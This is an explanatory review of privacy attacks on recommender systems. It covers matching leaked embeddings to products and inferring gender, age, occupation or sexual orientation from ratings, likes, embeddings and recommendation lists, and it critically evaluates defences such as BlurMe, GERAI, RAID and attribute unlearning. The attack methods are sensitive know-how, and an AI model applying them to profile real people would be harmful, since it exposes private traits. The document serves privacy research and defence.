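The researchers proposed the obfuscated descriptions in the table as a defence. An AI model rewrote each description to keep the general plot but remove titles, actors, directors and franchise names. This worked well for films when the attacker had only titles, but an attacker with descriptions still achieved an MRR of 0.46 among 1,000 films. The same AI model wrote both the obfuscated descriptions and the attacker's, so shared wording may partly explain that score. Obfuscation substantially reduced user re-identification only when the attacker had titles alone.

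Obfuscating the embeddings also made recommendations worse. On MovieLens, the recommender predicted ratings less accurately and ranked films in an order that agreed less with users' own ratings. Beková and Alves did not test whether customers would notice the difference.

The attack assumes that the attacker knows which language model produced the embeddings. To test whether an attacker could identify the model, the researchers embedded public texts with each candidate and trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs vectors, on each set of embeddings. The autoencoder trained on embeddings from the shop's model always reconstructed the leaked vectors with the least error. This shows only that an attacker can pick the right model from a short list that contains it.

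A shop could make the comparison harder by applying a secret rotation to all its embeddings. The rotation would preserve the similarity between every pair of products, so recommendations based on those similarities would not change, but the vectors would no longer line up with the attacker's. An attacker who could identify enough products by other means could work out the rotation and undo it. Beková and Alves did not test embeddings altered in this way.

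### What learned item embeddings reveal

Embeddings that a recommender learns from interactions are harder to match to items, because training starts from arbitrary numbers. Two shops with identical sales could end up with different vectors for the same product. An attacker therefore can't produce comparable vectors from public text, and needs to know which products some of the shop's vectors represent.

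Someone who knows enough of the items can infer the types of the others from their vectors. Barkan and Koenigstein (2016), in *Item2Vec*, learned vectors for 49,000 musical artists purely from who listened to whom on Microsoft's Xbox Music service. They predicted each artist's genre by a vote among the eight nearest artists. The vote matched a web catalogue for 86.4% of the 2,500 most popular artists and 68% of a sample of artists with fewer than 15 listeners. Some disagreements were errors in the catalogue, which listed the rapper DMX as R&B. The paper does not report the accuracy of always guessing the most common genre, so it is hard to tell how much the vectors helped.

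More recent work has found similar information in other recommenders. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector with a small number of active features, and found features that responded mainly to science fiction, comedy, horror or children's items. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) reports that most features in another type of recommender also corresponded to single concepts. *GenZ* (2025) instead predicted the learned embeddings of Netflix films from facts about the films, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.59 to the real ones. The useful facts were mostly particular actors and composers, awards, franchises and release dates, rather than plots. The predictions were partly right, but cosine similarity doesn't measure how often an attacker could use them to pick the correct film from a catalogue.

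There is little evidence that these embeddings endanger anyone's privacy, because none of this research was designed as an attack. A genre also reveals less than a title, although "diabetes supplies" would reveal nearly as much about Ana as the name of her meter. No one appears to have tested how few labelled items an attacker would need to sort the rest of a shop's catalogue into categories.

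## Inferring gender, age and occupation from likes and recommendations

People's interactions often vary with their gender, age and occupation, so an attacker may be able to infer these attributes even if the recommender has never stored them. The attacker starts with users who disclosed the attribute, perhaps on a public profile, trains a classifier to predict it from their items, recommendations or embeddings, and then applies the classifier to users who kept it private. *LEGO* (2025) calls these stages exposure, training and attack. The disclosing group can be small, and *FedAU2* (2025) gives 20% of users as an example. Fang and colleagues cite the case of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that inferred Facebook users' attributes from the pages they liked and used the results to target advertisements.

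Suppose, among users who disclosed their gender, 30% of the women and 10% of the men have rated a costume drama, while 20% of the women and 40% of the men have rated a war film. For someone who has rated both, the drama triples the odds of being a woman and the war film halves them. On a site where 28% of users are women, the odds rise from 28:72 to 42:72, a probability of 37%, so the attacker should still guess "man". This calculation treats the two films as independent. Logistic regression, a common classifier in these studies, instead learns a weight for each film, so it can account for films that the same people tend to watch.

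Researchers can test such a classifier only on people whose gender, age or occupation they know, usually because those people disclosed it. People who keep this information private may behave differently, so the attack could be less accurate for them.

### Film ratings and BlurMe

In *BlurMe*, Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis (2012) showed that a recommender could infer users' gender from their film ratings alone. They used MovieLens-1M, which records only two genders and has 4,331 male and 1,709 female users. Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019) rebuilt the system in *BlurM(or)e* and report that the original reached 80.2% accuracy with logistic regression. The best method they knew of used deep learning and reached 82%.

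BlurMe is also the name of a method for hiding a user's gender by adding invented ratings. It uses the weights from logistic regression to list the films most typical of women and of men, then adds ratings for films on the other gender's list to each user's profile. At a setting of 5%, a man with 100 ratings gets five more, all for films typical of women. Each invented rating is either the film's average rating or the rating the recommender predicts for that user.

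Weinsberg's team tried choosing films at random from the list, favouring those with large weights, and always taking the film with the largest weight. These are the classifier's accuracies as Strucks and colleagues report them:

| How BlurMe chooses films | No extra ratings | 1% extra | 5% extra | 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Favouring large weights | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
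| Largest weight first | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

The average MovieLens user has 166 ratings, so 1% is about two more films. But an accuracy of 2.5% doesn't mean that BlurMe has hidden a user's gender. Strucks and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows about the extra ratings can reverse every answer and be right 97.5% of the time. Even at the 5% setting, reversing the answers would give an accuracy of 82.7%, which is better than the attack on the original data.

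An attacker might also notice the extra ratings. In the rebuilt system, the film *Persuasion* had about ten times its original number of ratings. Strucks's team therefore stopped adding ratings to a film once its count had doubled, and removed some ratings from users who had at least 200. With 10% extra ratings, this version reduced the attacker's accuracy from 76% to 19%. The changes are harder to detect, but an attacker who detected them could still reverse the answers and be right 81% of the time.

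The results also depend on details of the classifier. When Strucks's team rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, accuracy on the original data rose to 81%, and BlurMe's strongest setting reduced it only to 70%. After the rescaling, the classifier may have spread its weight across more films, so a few invented ratings mattered less.

Weinsberg and colleagues reported that adding invented ratings had an insignificant effect on recommendations. In the rebuilt system, the typical error in predicted ratings fell from 0.877 to 0.839 stars. This drop may not mean better recommendations for users, because invented ratings that equal a film's average would be easy to predict if any were in the test data.

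### Choosing what to ask

A recommender that wants to know a new user's gender can choose which films to ask about. Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, designed such an attack around the embeddings that many recommenders already learn. They model a rating as

rating = p<sub>u</sub> · q<sub>i</sub> + z<sub>i,t</sub> + noise

where the first term is the usual match between user and film, and z<sub>i,t</sub> is an adjustment for how people of type t rate film i. If the adjustment for a film is +0.3 stars for women and −0.3 for men, a woman should rate it 0.6 stars higher than a man whose tastes otherwise match hers.

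In the simpler version of the attack, the system first asks users to rate the films with the widest gaps. In the other, it chooses each film based on the answers so far, to minimise the expected chance of a wrong guess. With about 20 films, this second version came reasonably close to the accuracy of classifiers that used complete histories. Users would notice nothing suspicious, because new users expect to rate a few films, and the recommendations were about as good as when the system asked about random films. However, the researchers could ask only about films that a user had already rated. Real users will not have seen many of the most revealing films, so the attack would need more questions.

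The same study tested several classifiers on complete histories and measured AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Logistic regression reached 0.865 for gender on MovieLens and 0.906 for distinguishing users aged 18 to 35 from those aged 36 to 65. With ratings of up to 50 television programmes, it reached 0.778 for distinguishing Democrats from Republicans.

### Facebook likes

The best-known study of this kind used Facebook likes, which were public by default at the time. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 American volunteers. They built a matrix of users and liked pages, compressed each person's row into 100 numbers (30 for a few attributes with less data), and used regression to predict attributes from those numbers. These are the AUCs for some of the attributes:

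| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or Caucasian American | 0.95 |
| Gender | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 0.75 |
| Whether parents stayed together until the user was 21 | 0.60 |

Few of the predictions relied on obvious clues. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the classifier had to combine weaker signals from popular pages such as Britney Spears's. Even one randomly chosen like gave some information, and each additional like added less than the one before.

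Kosinski and colleagues describe the AUC of 0.88 as correct discrimination between gay and heterosexual men "in 88% of cases", which is easy to misread as the share of men classified correctly. It means that, given one randomly chosen gay man and one randomly chosen heterosexual man, the classifier would rank them correctly 88% of the time. Only 4.3% of men in the study were labelled gay, so labelling every man heterosexual would be correct for 95.7% of them without identifying any gay men.

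Assuming both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the AUC implies that a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of heterosexual men would catch about half of the gay men. Only about 31% of the men it flagged would be gay, though that is seven times the rate among all the men. The labels came from the "Interested in" field on people's profiles, so the study measured how well likes identify men who were open about being gay on Facebook.

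Later studies have extended the method to other attributes. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from likes and status updates. The correlation with actual income was at most 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The 2025 Amazon study described in the first section found similar signals in purchases, including signs of diabetes.

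### The majority guess

In MovieLens-1M, 71.7% of users are men, so always guessing "man" is right 71.7% of the time. Weinsberg's 80.2% accuracy in predicting gender is 8.5 percentage points above that baseline.

Balanced accuracy corrects for unequal groups by averaging the shares of men and women the classifier gets right. Always answering "man" scores 100% for men and 0% for women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. AUC is also unaffected by group sizes, and always answering "man" has an AUC of 0.5 because it ranks everyone equally. *FedAU2* avoids the problem by using equal numbers of men and women.

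Accuracy and balanced accuracy can diverge for the same attack. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz et al., 2022) reports an attempt to infer gender from the user embeddings of MultVAE, a neural recommender that compresses each person's history into a short vector. On MovieLens-1M, the attacker's accuracy was 69.2%, lower than always guessing the majority gender would achieve, but its balanced accuracy was 70.7%. Together, these figures imply that the attacker correctly identified about 67% of men and 74% of women.

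Among 1,000 users with the same gender split, that attacker would answer "woman" for about 210 women and 235 men. About 47% of those answers would be right, although only 28% of the users are women, so the attack does extract some information about gender. It still makes more mistakes than always answering "man" would, because the researchers balanced the training data and so trained the classifier as if the two genders were equally common.

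The right measure depends on the attacker's goal. An advertiser looking for women gains from a list that is 47% women instead of 28%, but someone who wants to classify as many people correctly as possible would do better by guessing the majority gender for everyone.

### User embeddings

A user embedding reveals at least as much about an attribute as the scores computed from it, as Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. If p is the embedding, s the score and d the attribute, then

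I(p; d) ≥ I(s; d)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another, in bits. After training has fixed the item embeddings, the score is just a calculation on p, and a calculation can't add information about the person. By the same reasoning, a person's interactions reveal at least as much as their embedding, provided the recommender learned about that person only from those interactions. A classifier may still find the embedding easier to use because it is much shorter.

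Resheff and colleagues also conclude that any meaningful recommender must reveal something about relevant attributes, but their proof requires a very demanding condition. The predictions must provide more information about what a user likes than would still be missing if the attribute were known. Suppose a site has equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men like a certain film. The uncertainty about whether a random user likes it is 1 bit, and knowing the user's gender reduces this only to 0.97 bits. In this case, the proof applies only if the predictions provide more than 0.97 bits, which would make them almost perfect.

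Their experiment is better evidence of a leak. They trained a recommender on MovieLens-1M and used its embeddings to predict gender with 77.8% accuracy and age group with 44.9%. Always guessing the largest of the seven age groups would be right 34.7% of the time. Shortening the embeddings from 50 numbers to 10 protected users very little, since the accuracies only fell to 77.0% and 41.3%.

More recent tests have found a similar signal. *RAID* (2025), which proposes a defence, reports balanced accuracies of 70% to 75% for predicting gender from the undefended embeddings of three recommenders.

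### Recommendation lists

An outsider is much more likely to see someone's recommendations than their embedding, perhaps because the person has posted a screenshot. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists*, tested how much such a list reveals with an attack called RAPI. The attacker always has the target's top-20 list and the attributes of some other users, but may also have further information:

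| Scenario | What the attacker can also use |
|---|---|
| 1. Outside observer | Nothing more; the classifier sees only item numbers |
| 2. Developer | The recommender's own item embeddings |
| 3. Researcher | Embeddings of item titles from BERT, a language model |
| 4. Researcher with histories | Title embeddings and some other users' interactions |

In the first two scenarios, the attacker uses an ordinary classifier. RAPI itself applies to the other two. In scenario 4, it works in three steps:

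1. The attacker trains several kinds of recommender on the histories they have and compares each one's lists with the real lists. They keep the closest match as a surrogate, whose item embeddings they can inspect.
2. They lengthen the target's list from 20 items to 50 by adding the items whose embeddings are most similar to those already on it. If an item appears in none of the histories, the surrogate has no embedding for it, so a small model converts its title embedding into the surrogate's format.
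3. A classifier learns how much weight to give each item, adds up the weighted embeddings, and predicts the attribute from the total.

The real recommender in the main tests was LightGCN, and the best surrogate was matrix factorisation, a much simpler method. On MovieLens, about 62% of the items in the surrogate's top-20 lists were also in LightGCN's. An attacker can therefore build a useful imitation without knowing what kind of model the company uses.

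The longer list can't contain anything new about the target, because the attacker derives the added items from the original 20. It can only make the existing information easier for the classifier to use. Lengthening the list further, from 50 items to 120, raised gender accuracy on MovieLens by just 0.3 points.

The next table gives the highest accuracy in scenario 1, where a neural network worked best, and in scenario 4. The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the most common category, or the lowest accuracy that guess could have with that number of categories.

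| Data | Attribute | List alone | Most access | Majority guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, films | Gender | 71.0% | 76.4% | 71.7% |
| MovieLens-1M, films | Age, 7 groups | 35.0% | 46.5% | 34.7% |
| MovieLens-1M, films | Occupation, 21 groups | 12.8% | 21.4% | At least 4.8% |
| LastFM-1k, music | Gender | 56.8% | 64.8% | At least 50% |
| Book-Crossing, books | Age, 7 groups | 18.0% | 23.9% | At least 14.3% |
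| Cold-Rec, news, videos and advertisements | Gender | 56.9% | 67.6% | At least 50% |

With only the list, the neural network's gender accuracy on MovieLens ranged from 68.0% to 71.0%, depending on how many other users had disclosed their gender. If the test set had the same share of men as the whole dataset, the attacker would have done at least as well by always answering "man". The result for age is also no better than the majority guess. Accuracy for occupation was 12.8%, compared with the 4.8% expected from random guessing, but always naming the largest occupation would do about as well if it made up an eighth of the users.

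The lists may still contain some information about gender. Zhang and Liu do not report balanced accuracy or AUC, but they give F1 scores for gender on MovieLens, and the neural network scored 0.64 with the list alone. Always answering "man" would score 0.42 if they took a simple average of the F1 scores for men and women, or 0.60 if they weighted the average by group size. The network's score is higher than both, so it probably recognised some of the women.

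The results are stronger when the attacker has more access. Even when only a tenth of users had disclosed their gender and a tenth had shared their histories, RAPI was right 75.2% of the time. The attacker still had only a list for the target, so a list can improve on the majority guess if the attacker knows enough about other people. The improvement is small, though, and in a single test on a tenth of MovieLens users (604 people), chance alone would typically move the accuracy by nearly two points.

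Zhang and Liu also used RAPI to attack FairMI, a recommender designed to keep private attributes out of its embeddings, and concluded that the attack remained effective. In scenario 3, however, RAPI's accuracy was between 71.7% and 72.1%, at most 0.4 percentage points above the 71.7% achieved by always guessing the majority answer, "man".

Hayder (2026), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, tested a different attack on lists of ten films and inferred gender with 71% accuracy on both Yahoo Movies and a smaller MovieLens dataset. Hayder compares this with 50% for a random guess, so it is again unclear whether the attack beats always guessing the majority gender. But when random films replaced every recommendation as a control, accuracy fell to about 51% or 52%. The accuracy of always guessing the majority gender would not have changed, so the attack must have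 used the recommendations.

MovieLens-1M allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of input for inferring gender:

| Input | Study | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Weinsberg and colleagues | 80.2% |
| User embedding | Resheff and colleagues | 77.8% |
| User embedding | Ganhör and colleagues | 69.2% |
| Top-20 list alone | Zhang and Liu | 68.0% to 71.0% |
| None (majority guess) | | 71.7% |

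The highest figures fall in the order the theory predicts, although the studies used different recommenders and classifiers. An attacker could also combine inputs. In *Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2021) assume an attacker who has both past ratings and current recommendations.

### Group patterns and individual data

All of these attacks combine a pattern in other people's data with evidence of the target's own taste. If the site deleted Ana's history and showed her the same bestsellers it shows newcomers, the attacker would still know the pattern but could only guess the most common gender, age group or occupation.

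A recommendation list can therefore leak Ana's taste, but it can't leak a record of her gender if the site never had one. Inferring her gender depends on her whole history, so deleting a single film would usually make little difference. If Ana published her ratings herself, the recommender has leaked nothing, and the attacker has only inferred her gender from information she chose to share.

Kosinski and colleagues make a similar distinction between recorded and predicted information, but argue that predictions can be just as dangerous. Their example is an American retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In some cultures, vouchers for maternity clothes could endanger an unmarried woman by revealing her pregnancy to her family, or by wrongly suggesting that she is pregnant.

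Some uses of such a prediction may still be unacceptable, even if the prediction itself is not a privacy violation. The distinction between a leak and a prediction matters because the remedies differ. Hiding Ana's history or changing her list can keep evidence about her from the attacker, but a guess based on information she has published can be limited only by rules on how people may use it.

Users like Ana gain little protection by keeping an attribute such as gender private, even if most other users do the same. In RAPI's third scenario, the attack inferred gender on MovieLens with 73.5% accuracy when 10% of other users disclosed theirs, and 73.9% when 90% did.

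## Defences that hide user attributes

A recommender's developers can try to hide a user's gender or age by altering the interactions before training, changing how the model learns, correcting the embeddings of a trained model, or editing the list of recommendations it shows. Each defence protects only the data produced after it is applied, so anyone who has a user's original ratings can still run a gender classifier on them, even if the user's embedding no longer reveals gender.

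### Removing telltale items

BlurMe works on the input by adding ratings typical of the other gender. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, compared adding items with removing them. For a man, each item gets the score

(share of men who have it − share of women who have it) / (the larger of the two shares)

and for a woman the sign is reversed. If 30% of women and 10% of men have seen a costume drama, it scores 0.67 for a woman. The program selects users whose items are more typical of their gender than average. It then takes up to a tenth of their items, starting with the most typical, and deletes each with a probability equal to its score, so the drama would go two times in three.

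The attacker in this test was trained on other users' altered histories and saw only altered histories when predicting gender. On MovieLens-1M, removing items lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy from 61.8% to 56.6% and made the recommendations 1% to 2% worse. Adding items typical of the other gender raised the balanced accuracy to 83.3%, and to 87.5% when the program always chose the most extreme items. The attacker could use the added films to identify the user's gender, the same weakness that Strucks and colleagues pointed out in BlurMe.

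The 5-point improvement from removal might disappear against a better attacker. Other researchers' classifiers reached balanced accuracies of 70% or more on embeddings learned from the same dataset. An embedding can't contain more information about a person than the history it was learned from, so the attacker in this test probably missed much of what the histories revealed. The program also has to know each user's gender to hide it.

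### GERAI

GERAI, which Zhang and colleagues developed in 2021, is a graph recommender that adds noise to its input and its training objective. Besides interactions, it uses each user's gender, age and occupation, and statistics such as their average rating. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has the user's past ratings and top-K list, and that the company running the recommender is trusted.

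The program adds the input noise before the features leave the user's device. The main tests use a local privacy budget of ε = 20. At this setting, the program picks eight features at random, gives each an equal share of the budget (2.5), and blanks the rest. It scales a numerical feature to lie between −1 and 1, then replaces it with a random number between −1.8 and 1.8. About 78% of the time, that number comes from a narrow band around the true value, such as −0.4 to 0.4 for a true value of 0.

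The program handles categories differently. For example, it stores a man's gender as a 1 for "man" and a 0 for "woman", then keeps the 1 with a probability of 50% and changes the 0 to a 1 with a probability of 7.6%. The result is "man" alone 46% of the time, "woman" alone 4% of the time, and both or neither 50% of the time. When only one gender is marked, it is correct 92% of the time.

The other noise goes into the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Let x be the amount by which an item Ana bought outscores one she didn't. The usual loss is −ln(1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)), which GERAI replaces with a simpler curve:

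loss ≈ 0.693 − x/2 + x²/8

At x = 1 the curve gives 0.318, close to the true 0.313. Its simpler form lets Zhang's team calculate the most that one training example could change the curve's coefficients, and so how much noise would hide that change. For embeddings of d numbers, the maximum change is d + d²/4, or 960 when d is 60. They divide this by ε, here 0.4, and by the number of training examples to get the scale of the noise, which is 0.03 for 80,000 examples.

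Zhang and colleagues prove that each stage satisfies differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one record can change the output. Neither proof limits how well someone can infer gender. One stage uses an ε of 20, which allows a given noisy report to be up to 485 million times as likely for one user as for another. The other stage's ε of 0.4 is much stricter, but it covers only a single training example, which compares one item a user has interacted with to one they haven't, whereas gender shows in the user's whole history.

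The evidence therefore has to come from the attacks. Zhang's team used MovieLens-100K and trained a two-layer neural network on 80% of the users. The table gives its F1 scores with lists of five items, along with the recommenders' hit ratios:

| Recommender | Gender | Age | Occupation | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph recommender, no defence | 0.851 | 0.697 | 0.277 | 0.365 |
| BPR, a standard method without personal features | 0.810 | 0.693 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
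| RAP, trained against an attacker | 0.787 | 0.661 | 0.260 | 0.319 |
| GERAI | 0.760 | 0.677 | 0.260 | 0.333 |

GERAI reduced the graph recommender's hits by 9% and lowered the gender score by 0.09. Either kind of noise alone provided most of that protection. The gender score was 0.788 with noise only in the features and 0.791 with noise only in the loss.

The unprotected graph recommender leaked so much partly because it used people's actual gender as an input. BPR doesn't use gender, recommends better than GERAI, and leaks only somewhat more. With lists of 20 items, the gender inference scores were 0.778 for BPR and 0.760 for GERAI. A shop worried about gender inference might do nearly as well by not collecting gender as by using GERAI.

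The F1 score of 0.760 also doesn't clearly show how much the recommendations leak. The attacker had each user's unaltered ratings, which GERAI can't protect, and no test used an attacker who had only the ratings. If the F1 score is micro-averaged, it equals accuracy, and always guessing "man" would score about 0.71 on this dataset.

### Training against an adversary

RAP is an example of adversarial training, in which the recommender learns alongside a classifier that tries to predict a private attribute. Resheff and colleagues attach one such adversary to the user embeddings for each attribute they want to hide. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the recommender tries to minimise

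recommendation error − λ × adversary's error

where λ sets how much accuracy to give up for privacy. If the adversary gives Ana's true gender a probability of 90%, its error is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. At 50% its error is 0.69, so the recommender gains by making her embedding less revealing. Ganhör and colleagues built the same idea into MultVAE, and *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (2024) extended that system to several attributes at once, including continuous ones.

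The formula rewards the recommender more when the adversary is wrong than when it is uncertain. If the adversary gives the true gender only a 10% chance, its error is 2.30. The recommender may therefore rearrange the embeddings so that this particular adversary classifies men as women, and a new classifier could then learn the new arrangement.

### Moving the groups together

*RAID* (2025) moves the embeddings of men and women towards a common distribution, without using an adversary. If the two groups' distributions matched exactly, no classifier could use the embeddings to tell men from women.

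The method uses the Wasserstein distance to measure how far the clouds are from a target. If the clouds were heaps of sand, this distance would be the least effort needed to reshape one heap into another, counting both how much sand moves and how far. The target is the Wasserstein barycentre, the heap into which all the groups' heaps can be reshaped with the least total effort.

Suppose each embedding is a single number, with women at 0, 2 and 4 and men at 6, 8 and 10. With equal weights, the barycentre of the two groups is 3, 5 and 7. Moving both groups there shifts each woman up by 3 and each man down by 3, which preserves the order within each group. That order carries information about taste, so recommendations can remain useful even though the embeddings no longer reveal gender.

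RAID limits the damage to recommendations in three ways:

- Larger groups get more weight and so move less. With 72% men, the barycentre in the example would be about 4.3, 6.3 and 8.3, so men would move by 1.7 and women by 4.3.
- A penalty keeps the barycentre from becoming too compact. Without it, everyone's embedding could end up in nearly the same place, which would hide gender but also erase taste.
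- The model keeps learning from interactions throughout. In the experiments, it trained for 5 rounds on recommendation alone, then for 15 on recommendation error plus the distance from each group to the barycentre. It recalculated the barycentre only at intervals, because the calculation is slow.

Like adversarial training, the method requires a group label for each user. To protect users who have never stated their gender, a site would first have to ask them for it. The method also handles only categorical attributes, so ages have to be grouped into bands.

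A shop that used RAID might still leak some information through its recommendation lists, because excluding items the customer already owns uses the interaction history itself, not just the cleaned embedding.

### Correcting a finished model

A company may want to protect an attribute after training, when the interactions are no longer available. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) introduced attribute unlearning for this case. The name can be misleading because the model was never trained on gender itself. Deleting records and retraining would not help, since the model would learn the same patterns from the remaining interactions. The method instead adjusts the embeddings to reduce two losses. The first measures how easily someone could tell the gender groups apart, and the second measures how far the model has moved from its original state. The method has two versions, one comparing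 individual users and the other comparing whole groups.

*Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2024) assumes an attacker who has users' embeddings and the attributes of some users, but not the interactions. *RAID* uses a similar attacker, and its experiments compare the three methods. These are the attacker's balanced accuracies for gender, where 50% is guessing:

| Data and recommender | No defence | Attribute unlearning | Adversarial training | RAID |
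|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, NCF | 74.9% | 50.0% | 51.8% | 50.0% |
| MovieLens-1M, LightGCN | 70.2% | 50.2% | 59.8% | 50.0% |
| Last.fm, NCF | 71.6% | 70.1% | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 73.1% | 72.5% | 77.9% | 64.4% |

Adversarial training made gender almost perfectly predictable (98.2%). This could be because the formula rewards the model when the adversary is wrong, although the researchers had also applied the method to recommenders it was not designed for. RAID did best overall but left a clear signal in the last row, so the groups can remain distinguishable in practice.

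Across all the tests, RAID lowered NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for hits near the top of a list, by an average of 6.0%. Unlearning lowered it by 8.5%, adversarial training by 14.8%, and noise in the embeddings by 59.4%. The figure for unlearning includes the Last.fm tests, where it changed almost nothing and so barely lowered NDCG. But unlearning sometimes gave a better trade-off than RAID between privacy and recommendation quality. With a matrix factorisation recommender on MovieLens, unlearning brought the attacker's score to 49.1% and lowered the hit ratio from 0.104 to 0.100, while RAID brought the attacker's score to 50.0% and lowered the hit ratio to 0.089.

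Hiding several attributes at once is harder than hiding one, because removing age can bring back traces of gender. *LEGO* makes a separate copy of the embeddings for each attribute, removing information about that attribute while keeping the copy close to the original, and publishes a weighted average of the copies. If the list of protected attributes changes, the company only needs to make the missing copies and recalculate the weights.

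LEGO averages a copy of the embeddings without gender and a copy without age, so the result could still contain some of both. Its theorem limits how much worse this average can be than correcting for all attributes together, but that limit grows with the size of the embeddings, and the theorem sets no limit on the leak. In tests, LEGO lowered NDCG by an average of 3.4%, compared with 5.6% for removing one attribute after another and 30.3% for adversarial training. For gender and age together on MovieLens-1M with NCF, it reduced the attacker's balanced accuracy from 71.9% to 56.3%. If that figure averages the accuracy for gender and for three age bands, random guessing would score about 42%.

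### Replacing items on the list

Hayder (May 2026) left the model alone and edited its output. The program keeps some of the top items and fills the other places with films drawn at random from the catalogue. This works with any recommender and needs no one's gender, but it protects only against someone who sees nothing except the list. The results for lists of five on Yahoo Movies were:

| List | Gender inferred correctly | Utility score |
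|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 kept, 2 random | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 2 kept, 3 random | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 1 kept, 4 random | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 5 random | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The utility score is the sum of the model's own scores for the items shown, divided by the sum for the original list. A list of random films therefore scores 0.32 without any personalisation. If 0.32 is treated as zero benefit, a list that keeps one original film retains only 22% of the benefit of the recommendations, while the attacker retains half of the advantage the original list gave. The losses were more even with ten-item lists on MovieLens, where five random films removed about half of the benefit and about half of the attacker's advantage.

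Shuffling, in which the program chose the two kept films at random from the model's top ten, reduced inference to 0.60 with a utility of 0.58. It protected users slightly more than keeping one film and adding four random ones, and gave better recommendations.

Hayder's 50% baseline ignores the share of men among users, which makes these falls hard to interpret. On MovieLens, always answering "man" would be right about 71% of the time, which equals the attack's result on the unedited list of ten and beats its result on every edited list. The fall from 0.71 to 0.57 therefore doesn't show that the edited list protects anyone from an attacker who knows the share of men.

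The attacker also did not try to pick out the random films. If the site drew new ones at each visit, someone who saw several of Ana's lists could ignore every film that did not reappear.

### Letting users choose what to hide

All of these defences treat users alike, including those who don't mind revealing their gender. Hu and Song (2024), in *User Consented Federated Recommender System Against Personalized Attribute Inference Attack*, let each person mark which attributes are private. Suppose Ana hides her gender and Ben doesn't:

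1. Ben's device uses his embedding and his gender to help train a shared gender classifier.
2. Ana's device runs that classifier on her embedding and adjusts the model until the answer is close to 50:50.
3. Both devices also train on recommendation, add noise to their updates and send them to the server.

Ana's device never uses her gender, so this design can hide an attribute without collecting it. A user who changes their mind after training can ask the server to apply the classifier to their embedding alone. In one test, this reduced the attacker's F1 score for age from 0.387 to 0.291 and the hit ratio from 0.829 to 0.768.

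Hu and Song also included a useful control, which was to stop training early, when the recommendations were about as good as with their defence. A less thoroughly trained model might leak less anyway. These are the results on MovieLens when users marked 30% of attributes private:

| Base recommender | Version | Hit ratio | Gender AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedGNN | No defence | 0.843 | 0.817 |
| FedGNN | Stopped early | 0.794 | 0.787 |
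| FedGNN | User choice | 0.783 | 0.631 |
| FedNCF | No defence | 0.784 | 0.755 |
| FedNCF | Stopped early | 0.742 | 0.653 |
| FedNCF | User choice | 0.734 | 0.602 |

The filter protected user attributes far more than early stopping did in FedGNN, a graph recommender, but in FedNCF early stopping alone produced two-thirds of the protection. Few of the other studies compare their defence with early stopping, so some of the protection they report may also come from a worse model.

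A stronger setting lowered the AUC for FedGNN to 0.5 among users who hid all their attributes, while keeping 89% of the hit ratio. However, protecting these users depends on others sharing their attributes to train the classifier. At an AUC of about 0.56, the hit ratio was 0.75 when 30% of attributes were private but only 0.63 when all were, because nobody was training the classifier and noise was the only protection left. If predictions from a user's embedding are always near 50:50, that might also reveal that the user is hiding an attribute.

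Other federated designs use the private attribute on the device, but *FedAU2* points out that the updates sent during adversarial training can themselves expose it. The paper also finds that this training is unstable when spread across devices, so its method lets each device adjust its training based on how well its adversary performs.

### Stronger and retrained attackers

A defence trained against one classifier may fail against another. In a fair test, the attacker can build a new attack from the defended data, using any method.

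*RAID* contains the broadest test of this kind. The attackers were decision trees, support vector machines, nearest neighbours, several ensembles and neural networks of one to four layers, all trained on defended MovieLens embeddings. Against RAID, their balanced accuracy for gender ranged from 41% to 53%. An accuracy of 41% is no better protection than 50%, since reversing the predictions would give 59%. Attack accuracy also rose slightly as more users disclosed their gender, from 50.0% when a fifth did to 53.3% when four-fifths did.

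Adversarial training fared badly in the same tests. A new two-layer network inferred age band with a balanced accuracy of 71%, up from 62% without a defence, and a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 69%, up from 51%.

Zhang's team also tested GERAI against four other classifiers. All four were worse at inferring gender than the team's original neural network, so the results show little about how well GERAI would resist a stronger attacker. The results do support the objection to RAP, which was trained against a neural network. RAP leaked more gender information than GERAI to each of the four classifiers, and three of them did better against RAP than against BPR, which has no defence.

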